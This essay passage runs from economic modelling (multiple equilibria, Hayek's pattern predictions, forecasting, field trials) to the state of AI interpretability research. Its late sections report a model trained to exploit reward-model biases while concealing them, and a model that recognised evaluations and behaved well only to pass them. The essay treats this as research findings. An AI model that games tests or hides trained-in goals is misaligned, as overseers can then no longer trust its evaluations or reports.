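Two people are enough to cause trouble. Suppose Anna owns 2 loaves of bread and r bottles of wine, and Ben owns r loaves and 2 bottles, where r = 2^(8/9) − 2^(1/9), or about 0.772. Let q be the price of a loaf, measured in bottles. Anna wants q^(1/9) bottles of wine, which is close to one bottle at any ordinary price, and spends everything else on bread. Ben wants q^(−1/9) loaves and spends everything else on wine. Their total excess demand for bread is

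$$Z(q) = q^{-1/9} - q^{-8/9} + r\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)$$

Excess demand for bread is zero when a loaf costs half a bottle of wine, one bottle or two bottles. Anna and Ben have consistent preferences, but these don't determine the price. This is because when bread gets more expensive, Anna can sell less of it and still get her wine, so the supply of bread falls as its price rises. If a loaf costs slightly more than one bottle, there is a small shortage, which pushes the price up towards two.

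Many economists avoided such problems by treating all consumers as one "representative agent", a rational person whose choices stand for the total. This guarantees a single stable equilibrium, but Kirman argues that nothing justifies the assumption. Even if the agent's choices match people's total choices today, the agent may respond differently from them to a new policy, since policies affect people unequally. Michael Jerison showed in 1984, with a numerical example of two people, that the agent can also prefer one situation to another when every real person prefers the reverse. An economist who judged policies by the agent's welfare could recommend one that made everybody worse off.

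Kirman adds that the assumption makes failed tests hard to interpret. In American data, total consumption responds less to changes in income than one theory of saving predicts for a single person. Economists proposed elaborate changes to the theory, but Richard Clarida found that people of different ages could together produce this weaker response even if each of them followed the original theory. The test may therefore have failed because it treated the population as one person.

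Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that people with identical preferences and almost equal incomes can still produce any of the strange patterns. Differences between people sometimes make total demand easier to describe. Suppose a thousand people will each buy a ticket if it costs less than some personal limit. If everyone's limit is €5, sales drop from a thousand to none as the price passes €5. If the limits are spread evenly between €0 and €10, each extra euro loses about a hundred buyers, so total sales fall smoothly. Jean-Michel Grandmont found conditions under which widely spread preferences lead to a single stable equilibrium, even if people aren't rational, as long as they keep within their budgets.

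The current through a nerve fibre is smooth for a similar reason, since its many channels don't all open at once. So the theorem shows that economists can't derive an economy's behaviour from rationality alone and also need to know how people differ. It doesn't show that real economies are erratic.

### Hayek's pattern predictions

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Friedrich Hayek followed the mathematician Warren Weaver in distinguishing two kinds of complexity. In "unorganized" complexity, statistics about the parts are enough, as they are for a gas. In "organized" complexity, the outcome also depends on how the individual parts are connected. Hayek put markets in the second group because he thought prices depend on facts scattered among millions of people, which no observer can collect.

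Hayek concluded that economists can make only "pattern predictions", which describe the general kind of outcome but not its details. In his example of a ball game, someone who knows the rules can say what kinds of moves the players will make, but would need to know the state of their muscles and attention at every moment to predict the score. He stressed that pattern predictions are still scientific, because they can turn out to be false. He had set out the idea in a 1964 essay. According to an introduction to that essay, *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, he also argued that statistics about a population of computers would teach us little unless we also knew the code they run.

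In his 1974 lecture, Hayek made the pattern prediction that substantial unemployment was bound to return once inflation stopped accelerating, because inflation had drawn workers into jobs that only more inflation could sustain. American unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982 as inflation fell sharply. However, the last row of the table above gives the same result for a different reason: people expected more inflation than they got. A correct pattern prediction may therefore do little to show which mechanism is right.

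### Rail passengers and exchange rates

Hayek's claim that economists can't predict particulars has at least one good counterexample. In the early 1970s San Francisco was building a rail system, BART, and the economist Daniel McFadden tried to forecast how many commuters would use it. The usual models treated flows of travellers between districts like gravitational attraction, so they had no good way to represent a new kind of transport. McFadden modelled individual choices instead. In his model, the probability that a traveller chooses option i is

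$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

V is the attractiveness of an option, a weighted sum of features such as cost, travel time and waiting time. The probabilities reflect differences in taste between people. Because the weights are attached to these features and not to specific modes of transport, McFadden could estimate them from existing journeys and then apply them to a train nobody had ridden yet.

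McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of journeys to work, while his team forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses.

The formula itself may have contributed to the error about buses. Suppose 80% of commuters drive and 20% take the bus, and a city adds a train that is as attractive as the bus. The formula keeps the ratio of drivers to bus passengers at four to one, so it predicts that 67% will drive, 17% will take the bus and 17% will take the train. But the train would probably take more of its passengers from the buses than from the cars, leaving fewer bus passengers than predicted.

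This was a single forecast, and it was accurate partly because its errors cancelled out, as they did in some early climate projections. According to another account in Access Magazine (2016), few later forecasts for railways in other cities were nearly as accurate, though McFadden's methods were publicly available. The problem also suited his approach because most commuters choose how to travel without worrying much about what everyone else expects, which made much of the complexity unorganised, in Hayek's terms.

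Currency traders do worry about what others expect, and economists have done much worse at forecasting exchange rates. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading models on the dollar's value against several currencies, up to a year ahead. None was reliably more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same, even though Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual later values of variables such as interest rates and money supplies, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

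Later results are mixed. Nelson Mark reported in 1995 that economic conditions helped predict exchange rates several years ahead, but other researchers found that the result depended heavily on the period and the version of the data. Barbara Rossi concluded in a 2013 review that some predictors work for some currencies and periods, but none works consistently.

Bad forecasts don't necessarily mean that the models have the wrong mechanism, as Charles Engel and Kenneth West argued in 2005. Many models make the exchange rate s depend on present and expected future conditions f:

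$$s_t = (1-b)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} b^{\,j}\,E_t f_{t+j}$$

E means what traders expect at time t, and a value of b close to 1 means that the distant future matters a lot. Suppose each quarter's growth in f is half the previous quarter's growth plus unpredictable news, so that past growth explains 25% of the variance in present growth. If b is 0.5, past growth explains about 8% of the variance in the change in the exchange rate. If b is 0.98, it explains only about 0.01%, because traders have already taken nearly everything predictable into account. A model can therefore describe the mechanism exactly and still be almost useless for forecasting. This makes Meese and Rogoff's result weak evidence against the models, but it also means that forecasts can provide little evidence for them.

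### Simulating everyone in Austria

Agent-based models address Kirman's criticism by simulating many different people and firms that deal with one another directly. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces the use of real data in these models back to Barbara Bergmann's 1974 model of the American economy. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulated Austria at full scale, with about 8.9 million people and firms in 62 industries.

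The simulated people and firms follow simple rules. Firms, for example, forecast changes in output and prices using simple formulas fitted to past data, and buyers search for sellers instead of facing one market price. The group took most of the numbers in the model directly from official statistics. They started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, averaged 500 runs for each, and forecast up to three years ahead.

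They compared the agent-based model's forecasts with those of a one-lag formula, which predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's growth alone. For total output, the agent-based model's typical error was within 6% of the formula's at every horizon. They also tested a standard DSGE model, a structural model of the kind central banks use, in which rational households and firms plan ahead. Its typical error for total output was within 9% of the formula's. None of these differences was statistically significant. Three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was 49% smaller than that of a larger statistical model with eight variables, but there were so few forecasts that even this difference could have been due to chance.

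A simulation of 8.9 million people forecast national output about as well as a formula with one lag. Such formulas are hard to beat, so this is a respectable result, but it is weak evidence that the rules for individuals are correct. The simulated firms also use one-lag formulas to form their expectations, which may partly explain why the forecasts were similarly accurate. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge that they used revised data, and that the detailed Austrian tables of trade between industries appear four or five years late. A forecaster at the time would not have had these data.

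A much smaller model may do about as well. Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, simulated about 2,000 workers, using almost no input except one year's table of trade between industries. For Austria from 2011 to 2019, the model's forecasts of growth a year ahead were off by 1.22 percentage points on average. Jaraiz quotes typical errors of about 1.0 to 1.5 points for professional forecasts of advanced economies. In the five years without a major shock, the model's error was 0.42 points, slightly less than the best Austrian institute's 0.48.

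These comparisons are less favourable than they look. Nobody knows in advance which years will be free of shocks. Austrian growth averaged about 1.5% a year in this period, and guessing that figure every year would have given an error of only about 0.8 points, though choosing it in advance would have taken luck. The model also overestimated German growth by 3.7 points on average and French growth by 2.8, so it seems to omit something that matters more in those countries than in Austria.

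Agent-based models may be most useful for questions about particular groups or industries. Poledna and colleagues used theirs to trace how pandemic lockdowns would affect the economy, which a one-lag formula for total output can't do. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), a paper on software for running these models, reports that policy institutions increasingly use them to study housing markets, inflation and risks to the financial system. A model that forecasts national output accurately may still get these details wrong, so each use needs its own test.

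### Effects without a mechanism

Economists can also test a policy directly. In a field trial, researchers randomly choose which people or villages receive a programme. Those who receive it and those who don't are then alike on average in every other respect, including ones nobody has thought to measure, so the difference in their average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the programme's average effect. Researchers can make this estimate without knowing how the programme works.

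Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas used this method in 2010 to test whether people waste malaria-preventing mosquito nets they get for free, as some aid workers feared. They varied the price at random between clinics for pregnant women in Kenya. Raising it from nothing to 60 cents reduced the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points, and women who got free nets were no less likely to use them than women who paid. The trial provided strong evidence for free nets in those clinics without requiring a model of how households make decisions.

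When economists can't run a trial, they look for a natural experiment, in which events create a similar comparison. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. Average employment rose by 0.6 full-time jobs per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by 2.2 in Pennsylvania, a relative gain of 2.8 jobs for New Jersey. The textbook model of a competitive labour market predicts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment.

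The comparison assumes that, without the minimum wage increase, employment at New Jersey's restaurants would have followed the same trend as at Pennsylvania's. Random assignment would have made that assumption much safer. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records and found that employment fell. Card and Krueger replied with government data that showed little effect either way. Even if the original result was right, it couldn't explain why employment held up, so it was a poor guide to what a much larger increase would do.

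### Whether results travel

Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that people expect too much of randomized trials. Random assignment makes groups alike on average over many trials, but the groups in any one trial can still be quite different. A trial measures the average effect among its own participants. To predict the effect somewhere else, researchers need to know what it depends on, which they may not be able to learn from the trial alone.

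A trial of free textbooks in Kenya shows why an average effect measured in some schools may not hold in others. Paul Glewwe, Michael Kremer and Sylvie Moulin found that the books did not raise average test scores, but did help the pupils who were already doing best. The books were in English, which many of the children could not read well. Suppose a book adds 10 points to the score of a child who can read it and nothing to anyone else's. The average gain is then 1 point in a school where a tenth of the children can read it and 6 points where six tenths can. Someone who knows that the gain depends on reading ability can adjust the estimate for a new school, which is not possible from the average alone.

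The organisation that runs a programme can matter as much as the people who receive it. Tessa Bold and colleagues tested another Kenyan programme, which hired extra teachers on short contracts. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations where a charity ran it, but not detectably where the government did. In 2020, Eva Vivalt collected results from more than 600 papers on 20 kinds of development programme. The same kind of programme often had very different effects in different places, and government-run programmes tended to have smaller effects. Taking such characteristics into account reduced the unexplained variation, so trial results do generalise to some extent.

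A programme can also have a different effect once everyone has it. If advisers help a few job seekers write better applications, those job seekers may get jobs that others would have got, and an ordinary trial would count this as a success. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this displacement in France by varying the share of young job seekers who received help across 235 areas, from none to all. Those who received help were more likely to have a stable job eight months later, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. Comparing areas as well as people revealed this interaction, which a trial in one area would have missed, much as biologists learn more by silencing both sides of a mouse's brain than by silencing one.

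Deaton and Cartwright therefore want researchers to use trials to find out why programmes work, as well as whether they do. This seems a reasonable compromise. Cohen and Dupas could answer their question about nets without knowing the mechanism, but anyone who wants to predict the effect in another country needs to understand at least part of it.

### One model for each question

Most economists no longer expect a single model to do all this. In *Economics Rules* (2015), Dani Rodrik describes economics as a collection of models that each isolate one mechanism, and says that economists usually add to the collection rather than replace old models with a better general one. Similarly, the Bank of England said in 2013 that it used a central structural model for forecasting and a suite of other models to cover what the central model left out or to check it.

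Each model is useful for only a limited range of questions. A one-lag formula may be the best way to forecast next quarter's output, but it can't predict the effects of a new tax. A model of commuters' choices can forecast demand for a train without explaining where the city's jobs come from. Lucas thought that structural models could predict the effects of policy only when governments follow stable rules that people understand, because nobody can work out how people will respond to a policy they can't anticipate.

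Economists still have to choose the right model, and Rodrik regards this as a skill rather than a procedure. He recommends checking the assumptions that a model's conclusion depends on most. For the relation between inflation and output, the critical assumption is that people's inflation expectations do not change, and a central bank can check this by regularly surveying households and firms.

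## Evidence from large neural networks

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott cite sciences like these when they argue that researchers should stop trying to explain large neural networks part by part. Their AI Frontiers article of May 2025 makes three claims and draws a conclusion from them:

- Large neural networks are complex systems, in which a huge number of parts interact through many weak connections.
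- Scientists study complex systems by starting from high-level patterns. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists add up the contributions of single neurons.
- More than a decade of mechanistic work on neural networks has produced almost nothing of lasting use.
- So researchers should start from high-level representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, and put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability.

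Hendrycks and Hiscott were partly responding to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. A month earlier, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he had bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

Both sides accept that large networks are complex systems. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, since engineers set the conditions but not the structure that results. The interpretability researchers Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath make a similar comparison on Neuronpedia, a website about how language models work internally. They compare models to living organisms, whose mechanisms nobody designed. But biologists routinely study those mechanisms, so the comparison is not a reason to avoid studying mechanisms in networks.

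The claim about high-level patterns is partly right, since no biologist starts from subatomic particles. But the work that led to drugs against PCSK9 started from a single gene, and the one-line climate equation includes a feedback parameter that depends on clouds. Features and circuits are also coarse-grained descriptions, because they leave out most of a network's numbers. The dispute is about which level of description is most useful, and comparisons with other sciences can't settle it.

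Hendrycks and Hiscott add that drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another, so it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's reasoning. But researchers can inspect a model's neurons, which drivers can't do with their own.

### Better access than to a brain

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed reasons why his job was easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network, without noise, while it responds to millions of inputs. He knows the strength of every connection, which the worm's connectome doesn't show. He can silence any neuron or edit any weight. Different researchers can study exactly the same network, so they all know, for example, that a certain neuron in the image network InceptionV1 detects cars. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron can't share it and will soon lose access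 to it. Interpretability researchers can also change how a network forms by retraining it differently.

Olah made a similar comparison in a 2026 talk at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if people can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee agreed but thought Olah had misjudged an audience that was mostly interested in animals. Olah's argument resembles Lazebnik's about the radio. Networks may be hard to understand even though they are easier to study, since Jonas and Kording had equally good access to the 6502 and still missed how it worked.

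People who reverse engineer chips can search for an adder because they know what designers usually build, but nobody has a list of parts for a language model. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network to a compiled program, but the comparison is weaker here because a programmer wrote the program, and most of its parts correspond to something a person had in mind.

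Scale is another problem. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. Companies also replace their models often, so a model may be out of use by the time researchers have mapped it, whereas biologists have studied the same species of worm for decades. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which makes it harder to study by observing its behaviour.

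### The record up to 2025

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their claim about poor results with several disappointing examples. One is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. The maps look convincing, but a 2020 study found that some barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so those maps can't have been showing what the network had learned. Another is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence but responded most to other kinds when researchers used a different collection of text.

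In 2023 a Google DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was at best incomplete.

Olah and his critics disagree about feature visualisation, a method that starts with random noise and alters it step by step until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. Olah counts this as an advantage over neuroscience, since everything in the resulting picture is there because it made the neuron more active. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the pictures are often too strange to interpret, and that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Both claims can be true, because knowing that a picture activates a neuron doesn't tell us what the neuron contributes to the network.

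These are good reasons to distrust explanations that only look convincing. But the article doesn't discuss circuit tracing, which Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier and which is better evidence for the mechanistic approach.

### Circuit tracing

Most neurons in a language model respond to a mixture of things. To try to get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the model's neurons do using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, they used 30 million features, with about 235 active for each word or piece of a word. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the answer, and remove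 its least important parts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

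This is a good result on the test of predicting an intervention. If the group had only removed the Texas features, a wrong answer might have meant that they had damaged something else. A switch to the correct capital of another state is much harder to explain as damage.

The graphs also revealed procedures that nobody had deliberately built into the model. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one pathway to estimate the rough size of the total and another to work out its last digit, as if from a table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When the model wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The group found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

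However, Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples because the method had worked on them. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. A quarter is well above Hendrycks and Hiscott's "roughly nonexistent", but a method with that success rate cannot guarantee that a model is safe.

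A brief explanation also leaves more out. Ameisen and colleagues calculated a completeness score, which is 1 when features account for all the important influences in a graph. For one prompt that asked a model to complete an acronym, the score depended on how many items they kept:

| Items in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can probably follow 27 items but would struggle with 236. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so even a complete graph would not describe the model in general.

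Replacing parts of a model is a harder test. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of an 18-layer model with the transcoder's features, and the resulting model chose the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that very easy cases would not inflate the figure. For the graphs, they corrected the replacement on each prompt so that its output matched the original's exactly, but this doesn't ensure that the mechanism matches. When they made the same change to the original model and to the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more over further layers.

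The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" supplied their first letters, but "National" hardly appeared. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly directs the model's attention, which the graph can't show.

A transcoder feature can influence every later layer directly, which keeps the graphs short but may hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small logical network with a known answer. The transcoder sometimes replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct connection from Dallas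 to Austin as well as the route through Texas. The direct connection could be a real shortcut in the model or one that the transcoder created.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

The transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

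$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here d is the pattern of activity for feature i, f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises using many features, so most values of f are zero. Researchers hoped the remaining features would be the concepts the model uses.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test of this. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to recognise harmful intent, including in prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from different collections, some with new jailbreaks. They expected detectors built from a few features to work best on the unfamiliar prompts, because such detectors would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

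The opposite happened. The simplest alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. On the unfamiliar prompts, it gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A detector based on a single feature failed to fit even the training prompts. One based on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on new ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, so the copy had lost relevant information.

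The features detected harmful intent less well than a linear probe, but that doesn't prove they are useless for explanation, since the probe doesn't explain anything either. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, and the probe may combine many weak clues, as a polygenic score does. But the group had predicted that the features would do well at this task, and when they didn't, it decided to give this research lower priority.

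The features were more useful for finding faults in data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because all the questions in the training data were harmless. The group removed this clue, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could discover such faults about as well.

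In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so the correct answer was known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder for autoencoders than artificial data, but the result makes it risky to treat an autoencoder's features as a list of a model's concepts.

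### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits the researchers found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

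One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the right quotation mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model did this task almost perfectly when the group fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, and badly when they removed only the circuit.

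Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, two opening brackets in 10 words and symbols average 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In 40 words and symbols, they average 0.05, so the model closes only one. The real model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

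This account does very well on the tests of understanding because it is short, correctly predicted a mistake in new cases, and was consistent with the results of interventions. The squid nerve is perhaps the only system described earlier with a comparably good account. But the group examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some of the components also have other functions elsewhere. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine.

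The main drawback is that making the weights of a network of a given size sparser makes it worse at predicting text, though easier to interpret. A larger network improves both prediction and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The largest language models have roughly ten thousand times as many. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable language models. They have therefore started to train sparse models to imitate the internal activity of ordinary ones, but the results so far are preliminary.

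### A description for every weight

The circuits explain selected tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead tried to describe single weights across all of a model's text. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "inside a number".

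To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If E₀ is the model's normal prediction error, E₁ is the error without the weight, and E_f is the error when the weight remains only where the rule applies, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{E_f-E_0}{E_1-E_0}$$

If removing a weight raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10, and keeping it only where the rule applies gives 2.02, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. A rule that applied everywhere would recover 100% without explaining what the weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule covered at most half the text, keeping the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and keeping it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%.

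| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of the story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. The last column shows why the rules need testing on new data. On the text used to write the rules, the ordinary models looked about a third to three-fifths as interpretable as the sparse ones, but hardly any of the ordinary models' rules held up reliably on new data.

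These rules describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it computes, so they are more like the results of a gene knockout experiment than a description of a mechanism. Even if every weight had such a rule, tens of thousands of them would not be a compact description, although another AI system might be able to read and use them.

### Looking for a planted goal

To repair a model, researchers have to find faults that nobody has pointed out to them. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This is a more realistic test than explaining how a model responds to a prompt about Dallas, because the teams looking for the flaw did not know the answer. But researchers would have to compare teams with and without the tools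 to measure how much the tools helped.

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing on a model with a flaw of this kind. Its developers had trained it on documents about supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They had then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also exploited biases described only in the documents, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

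The group found a feature for these biases. It was active in all 100 short prompts they wrote as conversations with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. For a question about law schools, suppression reduced the share of answers ending with advice to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share ending with advice to vote from 56% to 0%.

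Suppressing the features partly repaired the behaviour, so they were one of its causes, but not the only one. When the model recommended chocolate in soup, most of the influence came from other pathways that training had apparently created for recipes. Lindsey and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, and the documents had given the model a clear concept of the biases. A flaw that develops by accident may not have a feature that is so easy to find.

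### When a model recognises a test

Some people think researchers need to study only behaviour. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* points out that doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, and that employers judge people by what they do, not by brain scans. It proposes judging every interpretability method by its predictions. In a small trial, a linear probe did no better than chance on unfamiliar questions, while measures of the model's behaviour still predicted well. So probes don't always generalise as well as the one Smith and colleagues tested.

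Judging a model by its behaviour works only if it behaves the same way in tests as in use. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers don't want, fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the rate fell because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them.

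Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model worked, a technique called steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team warn that changes like this can have side effects, so some of the misaligned behaviour may have come from the disturbance itself. One way to check is to subtract random patterns of the same size. Still, the model had a perfect score before steering, and its behaviour alone gave no reason to doubt that score.

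This case supports part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion. Steering uses a high-level pattern without requiring anyone to know which neurons or circuits produce it, and here it worked better than sparse autoencoders. It also resembles the approach they developed and recommend, representation engineering, which finds patterns for traits such as honesty and strengthens or weakens them. But a researcher has to suspect that a model recognises tests before looking for the pattern, while features can lead researchers to possibilities that nobody had thought of, such as planned rhymes.

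The DeepMind team used the case to explain why they gave up trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They cited disappointing progress, autoencoder errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair, which makes ablations hard to interpret. They now choose a practical problem, try the simplest methods first, and measure whether they have solved it. Nanda, who leads the team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that these problems should connect to concrete safety goals. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarises Nanda's hope as identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, and using other methods to fill the gaps.

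In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that a ten-year limit would have ruled out their work. This is a fair warning against judging all research by its immediate uses. But practical tests also catch false explanations early. The DeepMind team say they learned little from months of making autoencoders more accurate, and much more from using them on real tasks. Researchers driven by curiosity can run such tests too, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists.

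### From a pattern to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose principles for deciding what a result shows about a network's mechanism. They treat the choice between neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis to test, and they expect the answer to depend on the behaviour being explained. A good level of description should also stay the same when unimportant details change. For example, separately trained autoencoders may find different individual features that occupy the same larger region of activity. Researchers have also found circuits that follow much the same procedure in models of different sizes, but use different components. If this is common, an account of one model may remain useful after its company replaces that model.

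They also separate four claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that some information is present. Researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many areas of the visual system, but only some of these areas predict how the person will classify it. Likewise, a probe that finds "Texas" in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information.

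To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's later activity or its answer changes too. Swapping Texas for California did this. Establishing a component's causal role, the job it does, takes a further step, because disturbing a component can spoil an answer by disrupting the parts that depend on it, as silencing Nif disrupted HVC in the finches. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to say in advance what should change and what should not. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features that prepare the model to name a capital stayed almost unchanged. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features and left the Texas features almost unchanged. These results support separate roles for the two groups.

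The last claim concerns organisation, meaning how the roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues' example is the experiment on mice that silenced one side of the brain and then both. Researchers could run a similar test on the two routes from Dallas to Austin by blocking only the one through Texas, then only the direct one, then both. If the model still answers "Austin" after losing either route but not after losing both, each route can back up the other. If it fails whenever the route through Texas is blocked, the direct route is too weak to produce the answer alone, or exists only in the transcoder.
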